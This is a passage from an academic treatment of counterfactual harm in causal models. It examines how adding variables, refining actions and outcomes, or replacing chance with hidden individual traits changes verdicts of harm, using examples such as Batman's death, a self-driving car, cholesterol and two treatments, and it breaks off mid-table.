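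The poison and antidote case has the same structure as Batman's death. Let A be 1 if the assassin does not poison the coffee and B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote. The victim survives if A ∨ B, and in this model A = 1 and B = 1 are only joint causes of survival. Halpern suggests adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison, PN = ¬A ∧ B, so that the victim survives if A ∨ PN. There was no poison, so PN is 0. When PN is held at 0, survival depends only on whether the assassin poisons the coffee, and the antidote is no longer part of a cause.

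This fits the common judgement that an antidote to nonexistent poison did not save anyone. But the same step makes the assassin's restraint by itself a cause of survival, and Halpern acknowledges that most people would not call it one. The same equations correctly make the heart attack a cause of Batman's death, so something other than the equations must distinguish the two cases. For harm and benefit, the default utility helps distinguish them. If the default for the victim is to be alive, surviving the coffee is neither a harm nor a benefit, whatever caused it.

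### Making anything a harm

The one-way result does not limit how many harms can appear. Take any event A that occurred and any person whose outcome o is below the default. Suppose only that the outcome variable O can take a better value, o*, and that O does not affect A. Add a variable N with the equation N = ¬A. Let O follow its old equation unless A and N are both 0, in which case O = o*.

The new model is a conservative extension. N is always the opposite of A unless someone intervenes on N, so A and N are never both 0 in a situation the old variables can describe. Since A occurred, N is actually 0. If we hold N at 0 and remove A, the outcome is o*. A therefore harmed the person, and if o* is the best outcome in the range, A did as much harm as any event could have done. In the simplest case, where a bad outcome B would have occurred regardless of A, the new equation is B = A ∨ N.

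Adding an intermediate step sometimes corrects the verdict. Suppose someone leaves a tap running and it floods a neighbour's cellar. Had the tap been off, the extra pressure would have burst a joint in the pipe and flooded the cellar just as badly. In a model without the burst joint, the flood seems to have nothing to do with the tap, because it would have happened anyway. Adding the joint reveals an ordinary case of preemption, in which the tap did flood the cellar.

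The same two equations can describe a passer-by, with A as her whistling and N as her silence. Holding N at 0 and removing A gives a dry cellar, so by the same calculation the whistling harmed the neighbour. But this requires her to be neither whistling nor silent, which is impossible because silence is the absence of whistling, not an effect of that absence. Halpern likewise says of his own added variables that an equation like N = ¬A must not be a definition, because then we could not intervene on N.

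Silence must follow when whistling stops, but a joint need not burst when a tap is off. So a fact about the world rules out the spurious harm, and the equations of the original model do not contain that fact.

Two extensions of the same model can give opposite verdicts if they represent different mechanisms. Halpern discusses an example from the philosopher Weslake in which three switches control a lamp. Each switch can be at −1, 0 or 1, and the lamp is on if at least two switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1 and the other two are at −1. Suppose first that the mechanism detects matching switches, and that the extended model has a variable for each position to represent whether at least two switches are there. The two switches at −1 keep the lamp on whatever A does, so A's position is not a cause of the lamp being on. The lamp would behave in exactly the same way if the mechanism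 instead detected a position that no switch occupies, which in the actual case is 0. If we move A to 0, position 1 becomes the empty one. But if we also hold fixed that the mechanism did not detect position 1 as empty, the lamp goes off, so A's position is a cause.

If the lamp were a warning light that kept someone awake, whether switch A harmed them would therefore depend on how the device works inside. We could learn this by taking the device apart, but not by testing the switches and the lamp. However, Halpern also accepts "structuring" variables, which correspond to nothing physical and only organise a modeller's thinking about a case. He suggests that setting such a variable to a value other than the one its equation gives might represent a faulty connection. That may be plausible for an electrical circuit, but if a variable has no counterpart in the world, it is unclear what could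 make interventions on it possible or impossible, and the main safeguard against spurious harms is gone. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) offers rules of thumb for choosing variables, which Halpern says are certainly not definitive.

### Can normality keep verdicts stable?

Halpern's own remedy for endless alternation is to rank possible worlds by how normal they are, an idea he developed with Hitchcock. A world here is a complete assignment of values to the endogenous variables. On this approach, an event is a cause only if neither it nor the effect occurs in some world at least as normal as the actual one.

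To make verdicts stable, Halpern requires that any world in which a new variable departs from its equation not be at least as normal as the actual world. He also requires that the same changes to the old variables count as normal enough in the larger model as in the old one. Under these assumptions, he proves that a single event that is not a cause never becomes one in a conservative extension. The verdict on a single event can still go from yes to no, but it cannot then return to yes. The verdict on a joint cause can go from no to yes and back to no, as in Halpern's example of a vote recorded by two scanners, but it cannot go from yes to no and back to yes.

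He calls the condition on new variables strong. Because the ranking applies to worlds and not to contexts, the condition amounts to saying that whatever value a new variable actually takes is normal. He thinks this is often reasonable in practice, because we tend to leave out variables that have their expected values.

These theorems concern the updated definition, but the same reasoning works for the modified one. Suppose a single event becomes a cause only after we add some variables. Then we must be freezing at least one new variable at a value it would not otherwise have had, because freezing it at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. In the resulting world, some new variable departs from its equation, so the world is not normal enough to use. By the earlier argument, an event that was already a cause remains one, because the world that supported that verdict is just as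 normal as before. So under Halpern's conditions, adding variables never changes the modified definition's verdict on a single event.

The condition that secures stability also blocks the right answer in the standard cases of preemption. In the small model of Batman's death, the heart attack is not a cause. It becomes one in the larger model only because we remove the heart attack and hold K at 0, even though the cannonball then hits a living Batman and, by K's equation, should kill him. If worlds that break K's equation are not normal enough, the heart attack did no harm in the larger model either. For the same reason, Suzy's throw would not count as a cause of the broken bottle.

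The updated definition avoids this problem. In the small model, it counts both the heart attack and the cannonball as causes, since we may set either to 0 to show the effect of the other. When we add S and K, the cannonball stops counting as a cause, and Halpern's conditions allow that kind of change. Under the modified definition, neither event alone is a cause in the small model, so one has to become a cause when we add the variables, which the conditions forbid. His stability theorem therefore does not automatically carry over to a definition of harm built on the modified version.

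One could drop the condition on new variables but keep the ranking, with worlds ranked by how typical their events are. A world in which Batman has no heart attack and survives is plausibly at least as normal as the actual one, even if it contains a cannonball that oddly fails to kill him. The heart attack then counts as a harm. A world in which the assassin poisons the coffee and the antidote fails is less normal than what happened, so the assassin gets no credit for the victim's survival. Both results seem right, but the ranking does not exclude the spurious harm from whistling, since a world without whistling seems at least as typical as one with it. Halpern's stricter condition would exclude that harm, but it would also exclude the real harm from the running tap. With either version of normality, we still have to judge which variables are real.

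### Choosing which routes count

Richens and colleagues use path-specific harm for cases of preemption. In this approach, variables respond along the chosen causal routes as if the agent had taken the default action, and along all other routes to what the agent actually did.

In a simple example, a robber takes Bob's wallet. A second robber was following and would have taken it a minute later if Bob had still had it. Bob's utility is 1 with the wallet and 0 without it, and the first robber's default action is not to rob him. The first robber's action has a direct route to Bob's loss and an indirect route through what the second robber does.

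| Routes that count | Does the first robber take the wallet? | Does the second? | Bob's utility | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| direct route only | no | no | 1 | 1 |
| route through the second robber only | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |

The middle columns give the values that determine Bob's loss in each comparison. In the last row, the first robber's theft still counts, but the second robber responds as if the first had left Bob alone, so both act to take the wallet. Counting both routes gives the basic definition, on which the first robbery did no harm. Counting only the direct route gives the intuitive answer that the first robbery harmed Bob. This approach has the same effect as holding fixed that the second robber did not take the wallet, which the modified definition of causation would allow.

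Beckers and colleagues grant that a suitable choice of routes can match their definition in cases like this one, but they doubt that it always will. They object to leaving this choice free, and in the table it changes the first robber's liability from nothing to the full value of the wallet. The choice also matters for the injection, where the harm is 0.02 if only the route through the pain counts and 0 if the route through the protection counts as well.

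But Beckers and colleagues have a closely related freedom in choosing variables. Any causal model can be given a new variable on each arrow that copies the value at the arrow's tail and passes it on. This is a conservative extension. Freezing one of the copies at its actual value has the same effect as leaving that arrow out of the comparison, so every selection of arrows open to Richens and colleagues becomes a set of variables that Beckers and colleagues may hold fixed. Under their definition, there is harm if the outcome would have been better with any one of these sets held fixed. They avoid having to choose a route only because they count every route that their variables let them isolate.

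A modeller who uses path-specific harm must state which paths count, so others can challenge the choice. Stating it can also keep a verdict from changing when detail is added to the model. In the small model of Batman's death, the heart attack affects the outcome through a single arrow. The larger model splits that arrow into a route on which the heart attack kills him and another on which it stops the cannonball from killing him. If both routes count, the harm is still 0. It rises to 1 only if the modeller counts the first route and ignores the second.

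## Splitting actions, outcomes and causes into finer kinds

A modeller can also keep the same variables and change the values they can take. Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish two ways to do this. Refining a variable splits its values into finer ones, as when "treated" becomes a choice of doses. Enlarging its range adds a value for something the old values did not cover. Either change can turn a verdict of no harm into one of harm. Refining a cause can also show that the coarse question had no answer.

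### A rescue that breaks an arm

Betty is drowning in a river. Veronica grabs her arm and pulls her out, accidentally breaking it. Beckers and colleagues take this case from the philosopher Shiffrin, who holds that the rescue harmed Betty because Veronica could have pulled her out without breaking her arm.

Suppose that Veronica could have done so, and that Betty's possible outcomes have utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1. A coarse model records only whether Veronica rescued Betty and whether Betty survived. The abstraction map τ works as follows.

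| Fine action | Fine outcome | Utility | Coarse action | Coarse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave her in the river | drowns | 0 | no rescue | dies |
| pull her out, breaking her arm | survives with a broken arm | 0.8 | rescue | survives |
| pull her out safely | survives unhurt | 1 | rescue | survives |

The coarse model is an exact abstraction, because both kinds of rescue lead to survival. But it gives the wrong verdict if the default is being alive and unhurt. The only alternative to a rescue in the coarse model is no rescue, which is worse for Betty, so under that model the rescue did not harm her. In the fine model, a safe rescue would have left her with utility 1, so breaking her arm harmed her by 0.2.

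Of the three conditions under which verdicts carry over, only the utility condition fails. "Survives" covers two outcomes with different utilities, so no single value can match both. If we choose 0.9, each fine utility is off by 0.1 and the harm is off by 0.2, the most that the 2ε bound allows.

Whether the lost detail matters depends on the default. Beckers and colleagues point out that one could instead set the default at the utility of drowning, since getting out alive is presumably all that matters to Betty in her situation. The rescue then does no harm in either model. More generally, their formula for the amount of harm gives the same result if we lower every utility above the default d to d. The formula already caps the alternative's utility at d, and if the actual utility is above d, the harm is 0 with or without the change. The utility condition is therefore stricter than it needs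 to be, since a coarse outcome can combine outcomes that are not equally good as long as they are all at least as good as the default.

However, a default as low as drowning implies that Veronica would not have harmed Betty even by breaking her arm on purpose. Since the default may vary with the context, one could raise it for a malicious rescuer, but it would then reflect a judgement of Veronica's conduct as well as how Betty fared.

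The verdict of harm also requires that a safe rescue was possible. Klocksiem thinks it seems possible to rescue someone from drowning without breaking her arm, but that is a claim about rescues in general. If nobody could have done it in that current, Veronica's only alternative was to let Betty drown, so the rescue did no harm however finely we divide the outcomes. Beckers and colleagues' smaller model leaves out the safe rescue, so when they move to the larger model they both add an option and split an outcome. Splitting the outcome alone would not have changed the verdict.

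A related difficulty arises when harm is measured against a default action. Richens and colleagues' formula gives a harm of 0.2 if the default is a safe rescue and 0 if the default is no rescue. In the coarse model, a safe rescue cannot be the default, because it is the same action as the one that broke Betty's arm.

### Options that the model leaves out

The self-driving car injured Bob by steering into the safety fence. Otherwise it would have hit a stationary vehicle within 8 seconds. The built-in standard is that a driver needs 10 seconds to take control, so the manufacturer had limited the car to two actions in such cases: carrying on or steering into the fence. Bob objects that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury.

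Beckers and colleagues use F for the car's action, where 0 is carrying on and 1 is steering into the fence. FH and CH represent whether the car hits the fence and whether it hits the stationary vehicle. Given that the vehicle is there, the equations are FH = F and CH = ¬FH. Bob's own model adds a third action, F = 2, for alerting the driver, which he says leads to neither collision.

| | Hits the fence (FH) | Hits the vehicle (CH) | Bob's utility |
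|---|---|---|---|
| What happened (F = 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| F←0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F←0, CH←0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F←2 (Bob's model only) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a default of 1, steering into the fence harmed Bob in the two-action model (third row) but did not strictly harm him (second row). In Bob's model, it both harmed and strictly harmed him (last row). The amount of harm is 0.5 in both models, but on the counterfactual account there is no harm until Bob adds his option.

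The two-action model deletes an option from Bob's model, so it is a restriction of that model and not an abstraction. An abstraction map would have to send "alert the driver" to one of the two remaining actions. If the map sent it to "carry on", that action would have to leave Bob both severely injured and unhurt in the same context. Sending it to "steer into the fence" leads to a similar conflict.

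Ibeling and Icard allow τ to be undefined for some fine values. If we leave it undefined for alerting the driver, the two-action model counts as an abstraction, since it gives the correct result for both of its actions. But verdicts need not carry over, because the contrast condition requires every fine alternative to have a coarse counterpart, and alerting the driver has none.

No experiment with the two actions would reveal the omission, because everything the smaller model implies about those actions is true. The version of Méloux and colleagues' test that starts from coarse interventions would never include alerting Bob.

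For a single event, adding options can create or increase a harm but not remove one, as long as the old options keep their results. The reason is the same as for adding intermediate steps. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, a new option makes no difference unless the modeller chooses it as the default action.

Adding an option to a model can remove someone from a joint cause of harm. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a sergeant and a major who both order their soldiers to march. Suppose the march ruins a farmer's crops. If each officer could only have ordered a march or said nothing, either order would have been enough, so the two orders jointly harmed the farmer. But the soldiers obey the higher-ranking officer when orders conflict, and the model can represent this only if we add a value for some other order. In this finer model, the soldiers would not have marched if the major had ordered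 something else, so the major's order alone harmed the farmer. Changing the sergeant's order would have made no difference, and the minimality condition AC3 now excludes it from the cause.

A manufacturer therefore has a reason to keep the list of options short, and an injured driver has a reason to extend it. The dispute about Bob is partly factual. The 8 and 10 seconds count against him, although 10 seconds is a standard for drivers in general and not a measurement of Bob. The dispute is also about whether an option that the manufacturer ruled out in advance should count as an alternative. It seems reasonable to exclude that option when judging what the car did and to include it when judging how the manufacturer designed the car. Judging the design requires a variable for it, which Beckers and colleagues' model lacks.

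#### Choosing among several contrasts

Even with a full list of options, we still have to decide which ones count as contrasts. In Carlson, Johansson and Risberg's case of the Joker's tear gas, suppose Batman's utility is 0.6 if one eye is sprayed, 0.3 if both are and 1 if neither is, and the default is 1.

The Joker sprayed Batman in one eye and would otherwise have sprayed both. Compared with spraying both, spraying one eye did no harm, but Beckers and colleagues take every alternative into account and so find a harm of 0.4. The harm stays at 0.4 if we remove the option of spraying both eyes, but drops to 0 if we remove the option of leaving Batman alone.

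Merging outcomes can preserve a verdict of harm without preserving the amount. If we merge the two ways of spraying, and merge their outcomes into "hurt", the Joker still harms Batman, but the amount could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, depending on the utility we give to "hurt". Including options that are too generous causes less trouble. If the Joker could have given Batman a present instead, the default would keep the harm at 0.4.

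In another case from Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, the contrasts depend on where one choice ends and the next begins. Barney has a painful disease. Taking pill A on Monday and pill B on Tuesday would cure him, taking only A would partly cure him, and nothing helps without A. He has been misinformed about the pills' effects and takes only A. Taking A did not harm him, because the alternative was no cure. Skipping B did harm him if the default is a full cure. A modeller who treats the two days as a single choice will find that Barney's plan harmed him, since he could have taken both pills. That verdict is correct, but it doesn't show that Tuesday's decision was the harmful one.

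### Causes that mix kinds with different effects

In the rescue case, both the action and the outcome were coarse. If we merge the two kinds of rescue but keep the outcomes separate, the coarse model is no longer an abstraction of the finer one, because "rescue" would have to leave Betty both unhurt and with a broken arm.

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines 2004) illustrates this problem with total cholesterol, which depends on how much LDL and HDL cholesterol a person has. In the paper's hypothetical example, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it.

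| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

The numbers are stylised, and researchers dispute whether HDL itself protects the heart. The evidence on LDL is firmer. *Causal discernment and the direction of clinical research* (2026) cites a trial of simvastatin, a drug that lowers LDL, in 4,444 patients with coronary heart disease. Over a median of 5.4 years, 431 patients on the drug had major coronary events, compared with 622 on a placebo. But this result may include effects of the drug that do not go through LDL, and the paper draws a separate route for them.

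Suppose that Ana has high levels of both LDL and HDL, and therefore high total cholesterol. Did her high cholesterol harm her, compared with medium cholesterol? To leave chance aside, we can treat her risk as the outcome and let her utility be one minus that risk, which gives 0.7. Let the default utility be 1. If her cholesterol had been lower because she had less LDL, her utility would have been 0.9, so the harm is 0.2. If it had been lower because she had less HDL, her utility would have been 0.2, so her high cholesterol did her no harm.

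In the fine model, Ana's high LDL harmed her by 0.2, and her high HDL did not harm her. But "if her total cholesterol had been lower" could describe more than one alternative, so the coarse question has no answer until someone specifies how the total would have been lower.

No test of Ana's blood can show which kind of medium cholesterol she would have had, so the problem is not missing information about her. If Ben has medium cholesterol, by contrast, a blood test can show which kind of cholesterol is high. Compared with low total cholesterol, his level harms him by 0.4 if his LDL is high and not at all if his HDL is high. Sometimes other details of the case specify the alternative. If Ana complains that her doctor never prescribed a drug that lowers LDL, the alternative is specific enough, but the cause in question is then the doctor's omission.

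If high cholesterol harmed Ana because at least one way of lowering it would have helped her, then low cholesterol is harmful too. Someone with low levels of both kinds has a risk of 0.4, and extra HDL would have reduced that risk to 0.1 by raising their cholesterol to medium. Both claims are true relative to particular alternatives, but neither is a useful verdict on the amount of cholesterol.

The same ambiguity has occurred in real studies. Rubenstein and colleagues recount in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) that researchers once assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered total cholesterol, and that the experiments gave conflicting results about whether raising it made heart disease more or less likely. Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that no model with only total cholesterol and heart disease can be consistent with the one that separates LDL from HDL.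 *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) also rejects a reversed model, in which heart disease causes total cholesterol. In its numerical example, an intervention on LDL gives an average total cholesterol of 1/2, while the reversed model predicts 1/6.

#### When merging is safe

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the missing requirement the abstract invariance condition. If two fine values map to the same coarse value, they must have the same effects in every context, as described in the coarse model. The care home's doses meet this condition, but total cholesterol and the doses of aspirin that had different effects on the same person violate it.

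Spirtes and Scheines also give a version of their example in which merging the two kinds of cholesterol works for heart disease. The risk of heart disease is now 0.1 when total cholesterol is low, 0.8 when it is high, and 0.3 when it is medium, whichever kind is high. But HDL also affects another disease, which occurs with probability 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has a definite effect on heart disease and an ambiguous effect on the other disease.

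Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a homeowner whose front door is stuck and opens only with a solid push. To explain whether the door opens, one can merge a gentle push with no push, since neither opens it. This no longer works if any push sets off the burglar alarm.

This is a serious restriction for verdicts of harm, because Beckers and colleagues put everything that matters to the person into one outcome variable. A coarse cause must therefore be uniform in all of its effects on that person's welfare, not just the effect being studied. In an example from *Neural Causal Abstractions*, a food scientist argues that only a dish's calories matter for body mass index, so 5 grams of carbohydrate and 5 grams of protein, at 20 calories each, are interchangeable. Even if they have the same effect on a diner's weight, they have different effects on blood sugar if the diner has diabetes.

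Equal average effects are not enough either, because two drugs with the same cure rate can fail for different people, as in the example of the treatment and the coin.

### Refining, averaging or giving a range

The three main ways to deal with an ambiguous cause are to split it into kinds, average over the kinds, or report the range of answers. An example adapted from Xia and Bareinboim shows how they differ. An insurance company offers an expensive plan and two cheap ones, one good and one poor. It approves a claim with probability 0.9 under the expensive plan and the good cheap plan, but 0.1 under the poor cheap plan. Whether a claim succeeds under one plan is independent of whether it would have succeeded under another.

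Carla has the expensive plan, and the company rejects her claim. Her utility is 1 if the company approves the claim and 0 if it rejects it, and her default utility is 1. The expected harm of having the expensive plan rather than a cheap one is the probability that the company would have approved her claim under the cheap plan, which depends on which cheap plan she would have had.

| Approach | Expected harm |
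|---|---|
| Refine: compare with the good cheap plan | 0.9 |
| Refine: compare with the poor cheap plan | 0.1 |
| Average, if 80% of the company's cheap plans are good | 0.74 |
| Average, if 20% are good | 0.26 |
| Average, if both plans are equally likely | 0.5 |
| Range | 0.1 to 0.9 |

#### Refining

Splitting the cause is the most informative approach. It needs data on the components, but it helps even when those data are incomplete, because a question about LDL is clearer than one about total cholesterol even before anyone has measured Ana's LDL. *From Local to Cluster* (2026) applies this approach to groups of variables, defining a group's effect as the effect of setting every member rather than just their total.

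Refining can go on for a long time. LDL is itself a coarse cause if drugs that lower it through different targets affect the patient differently. But one can stop once the remaining differences no longer affect the person's utility, or change it only within the range above the default.

The refined model also gives a single overall verdict if, like Beckers and colleagues, we take the largest harm over all contrasts. Carla's overall expected harm is then 0.91, because the probability that at least one of the cheap plans would have paid is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. This is higher than the expected harm from either comparison alone, since in some contexts only the poor plan would have paid.

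#### Averaging

Xia and Bareinboim show that one can average in a principled way and still have a proper causal model. In their "projected abstraction", the coarse variable records only that a plan is cheap, and a new exogenous variable records which cheap plan it is. Setting the plan to "cheap" then means drawing one of the two plans at random, with probabilities suited to the customer's circumstances. They prove that such a model agrees with the fine model on every counterfactual question about the coarse variables, provided we interpret interventions as random draws of this kind.

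In one example, one company sells mostly good cheap plans and another sells mostly poor ones. A company affects approval only through the plan it sells. But the coarse model groups all cheap plans together, so a cheap plan has a 0.74 chance of approval at one company and 0.26 at the other, and the model needs an extra arrow from the company to approval. A reader could easily take this arrow to mean that one company treats identical plans more generously.

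The answer also depends on the weights, which researchers choose differently. Xia and Bareinboim weight each kind by how often it occurs. The 2026 paper *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, which measures the strength of causal influence at different scales, treats every fine state behind a coarse value as equally likely. Its weights would give 0.5 at both companies.

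Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, argue that any causal claim about an aggregate presupposes some such distribution, even if nobody states it. They work out the consequences for linear models. Suppose that an aggregate A is a weighted sum of components, with weights α_j, and that component j changes the outcome by β_j per unit. An intervention that raises A by one unit raises component j by d_j on average, where the α_j d_j must add up to 1. The effect of the aggregate is then

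β_1 d_1 + … + β_k d_k.

If each unit of LDL adds 2 to a heart disease score and each unit of HDL subtracts 1, raising total cholesterol by one unit adds 2 to the score when the increase is all LDL, subtracts 1 when it is all HDL, and has no effect when it is one-third LDL. If LDL rises by 2 units while HDL falls by 1, total cholesterol also rises by one unit, but the score rises by 5. Because these opposing changes can be larger and can go in either direction, the effect of one more unit of total cholesterol has no upper or lower limit.

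This matters because courts and doctors often rely on estimates from populations. Many of these estimates use an instrument, a factor such as a gene variant that should affect the outcome only through the treatment. In the linear model, a variant that raises only LDL would give an estimated effect of 2 for total cholesterol, and one that raises only HDL would give −1. Tsao and colleagues show that the estimate is correct for every intervention if the components have the same effect per unit of the aggregate. In a study of how years of education affect later wages, extra time in kindergarten would have to raise wages as much as the same extra time in high school. If the components' effects differ, the estimate is generally wrong unless the intervention changes the components in the same proportions as the instrument does, a case they consider contrived.

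The verdict of harm can also depend on whether one averages the utilities or the harms. If both ways of having medium cholesterol are equally likely, Ana's average utility with medium cholesterol is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55. This is below her actual 0.7, so by this method her high cholesterol did no harm. But the average of the two harms is (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1. When no alternative is better than the default, averaging the utilities first never gives a larger harm, because cases in which the person would have been worse off cancel cases in which she would have been better off. Richens and colleagues' definition averages the harms, and the purpose of a separate measure of harm is to keep benefits from cancelling harms.

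#### Giving a range

A range requires no weights, and Spirtes and Scheines regard it as the most informative answer when one knows nothing more about how the manipulation works. They also consider putting prior probabilities on the kinds, answering "can't tell", or giving just one of the possible figures. They call this last option misleading, and point out that a randomised trial of total cholesterol would produce such a figure. The trial's results would not show that they depended on how the researchers had changed the patients' cholesterol.

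A range can still support a verdict of harm if there is harm relative to every kind of alternative, since nobody then needs to say which kind they mean. Carla's expected harm is positive whichever cheap plan one compares with, although its size remains very uncertain. Ana's range runs from 0 to 0.2, so whether there was any harm depends on the alternative.

For a claim about a particular person, splitting the cause seems best. The person either had high LDL or did not, and we can reasonably ask someone who alleges harm to name the alternative. An average of 0.74 describes neither cheap plan and would be a strange basis for compensating Carla. It is more useful to a regulator considering a policy for many customers, provided the policy does not change the mix of plans. If the regulator required everyone to take a cheap plan, the company might sell more of the poor ones, and the old weights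 would no longer apply.

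## Replacing chance with hidden facts about individuals

A model may specify only that a drug saves 80% of patients, not which ones. A finer model can replace part of this chance with facts about individuals, such as whether a patient has an allergy. The possible actions and outcomes stay the same, and the results of every trial can too, but the amount of harm may change.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

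Richens and colleagues introduce their definition of harm with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1. Richens and colleagues explain this preference by calculating that Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. Beckers and colleagues agree that Treatment 1 is less harmful, but their figures are 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2.

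All four figures follow from three hidden traits, which Richens and colleagues assume are independent. Half of the patients are robust, meaning they survive without treatment. Forty percent are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. Patients on Treatment 1 survive if they are robust or not resistant, and patients on Treatment 2 survive if they are not allergic. The table omits the 64% who would survive on either treatment.

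| Patients | Share | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robust, allergic | 10% | live | live | die |
| not robust, not resistant, allergic | 6% | die | live | die |
| not robust, resistant, not allergic | 16% | die | die | live |
| not robust, resistant, allergic | 4% | die | die | die |

Richens and colleagues use no treatment as the default action, so the harm is the share of patients who die with the treatment but would have lived without it. Treatment 1 has no such patients, and for Treatment 2 they are the 10% who are robust and allergic.

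Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with both alternatives and take being cured as the default. Treatment 1 then harms the 16% of patients whom Treatment 2 would have saved. It does not harm the 4% who die whatever they take, because Beckers and colleagues find nothing to hold fixed that would save them. Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, which is 20% of patients. This includes the 16% who would have survived with no treatment or with Treatment 1. The other 4% are a case of preemption, since the drug kills them before the disease can. They would live without the drug if we held fixed that the disease did not kill them.

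The whole difference between 16% and 20% therefore comes from the patients who die regardless. With but-for causation and the same alternatives, both treatments would score 16%.

Refining the model further can also remove the difference. Suppose that Treatment 2 clears the disease in everyone and kills allergic patients only through a separate reaction, which has its own variable. Now take a patient who dies on Treatment 1 and would also have died on Treatment 2. She had no allergic reaction on Treatment 1, and if we hold the absence of a reaction fixed and switch her to Treatment 2, she lives. Treatment 1 therefore harms her too, and both treatments score 20%. Beckers and colleagues do not spell out their causal model, but their figure for Treatment 1 requires that Treatment 2 does not clear the disease in the patients it kills.

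The 16% also depends on Treatment 2 being available, since no other option would have saved anyone who dies on Treatment 1.

### What trials leave open

Suppose we know only that, in trials, 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive on Treatment 2. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Richens and colleagues measure harm as h, the share of patients who die on Treatment 2 but would have survived untreated. Given h, the two survival rates determine the size of every other group.

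| | Die on Treatment 2 | Survive on Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would survive untreated | h | 50% − h |
| Would die untreated | 20% − h | 30% + h |

No share can be negative, so h lies between 0% and 20%. Every value in that range is possible, because the allergy can be distributed in different ways. The next table gives three refinements with the same trial results.

| Who has the allergy | Harmed | Saved | Survive either way | Die either way |
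|---|---|---|---|---|
| only patients who are not robust | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| robust and other patients equally often | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| only robust patients | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0% |

The share saved minus the share harmed is always 30 percentage points, the difference between the two survival rates.

The same calculation gives a range of 0% to 20% for Treatment 1, so we cannot tell from the trials that it is harmless. We know that it is only because we were told that it does nothing when it fails to cure. When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit of the range in place of the harm. This is safe, but here it would give 20% for both treatments. The 16% that Beckers and colleagues find for Treatment 1 also depends on assuming that resistance and allergy are independent. Without that assumption, the figure could be anything from 0% to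 20%.

Researchers can narrow the range by measuring a relevant trait. Suppose half of the patients carry a genetic marker. Carriers survive 90% of the time untreated and 80% of the time on Treatment 2, while for other patients the rates are 10% and 80%. The overall rates are still 50% and 80%. But Treatment 2 must harm between 10% and 20% of carriers and at most 10% of the others, so the overall range is now 5% to 15%. This narrower range applies even if nobody knows whether the next patient carries the marker. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, show that the range shrinks to a single number only if, for each value of the trait, the outcome is certain either with or without the treatment. They call such certainty "a most unusual state of affairs".

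### What averaging preserves

Although trial results do not fix the expected harm, one kind of coarsening does preserve it. Suppose a coarse model omits a trait z by averaging over it. For the action a, the default action ā and any pair of outcomes y and y′, the coarse model then has

P(Y_a = y, Y_ā = y′) = Σ P(z) · P(Y_a = y, Y_ā = y′ | z),

where the sum runs over the values of z. Suppose also that the action neither affects the trait nor depends on it, and that utility depends only on the outcome. Multiply both sides by max(0, U(y′) − U(y)) and add up over all pairs of outcomes. The left side becomes the expected harm in the coarse model, and the right side becomes the average of the expected harms for the different values of the trait. The two are therefore equal.

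Adding robustness to the model does change the verdicts about individual patients. If the allergy is equally common among robust and other patients, half of the patients whom Treatment 2 kills were robust. A model without robustness assigns each patient killed a harm of 1/2, the probability that she would have lived untreated. With robustness added, the harm is 1 for the robust half and 0 for the rest. The average is still 1/2, and since Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, the expected harm is still 10%.

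Expected harm as Beckers and colleagues define it is equally stable. They assess harm separately in each context, and a context already includes the hidden traits. Giving a trait its own endogenous variable makes no difference, because the treatment does not affect the trait and holding the trait fixed therefore has no effect.

However, the coarse model must preserve the joint probabilities of the two outcomes. Matching the survival rates is not enough, as the example of the treatment and the coin showed.

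A variant of expected harm lacks this stability. Beckers and colleagues suggest weighting probabilities, because people sometimes treat small risks as zero and sometimes exaggerate them. Their formula applies a weight to the probability of each context, multiplies the result by the harm in that context, and adds up these products. In an example about driving, they give a probability of 1 in 2,000,000 a weight of zero. Suppose the model of Treatment 2 also records the results of 20 irrelevant coin flips. Each context in which the drug kills someone then has a probability of less than 1 in 10 million, so with the same kind of weights the total harm is zero. Adding up the probabilities of all contexts with the same amount of harm before applying the weight would avoid this.

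### Should doctors use these numbers?

Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that decisions about a patient should be based on the treatment's effect on her, not its average effect on people like her. The individual effect is usually unknown, but they show that combining trial data with data on people who chose their own treatment can narrow the range of possible values for the shares of patients helped and harmed.

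Dawid and Senn work through an example of theirs. In a trial, 49% of patients recover with a drug and 21% without it, and the rates are the same for men and women. The trial alone allows the share harmed to be anything from 0% to 21%. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose to take the drug, with these results:

| | Take it and recover | Take it, no recovery | Decline it and recover | Decline it, no recovery |
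|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 19% | 51% | 21% | 9% |
| Men | 49% | 21% | 21% | 9% |

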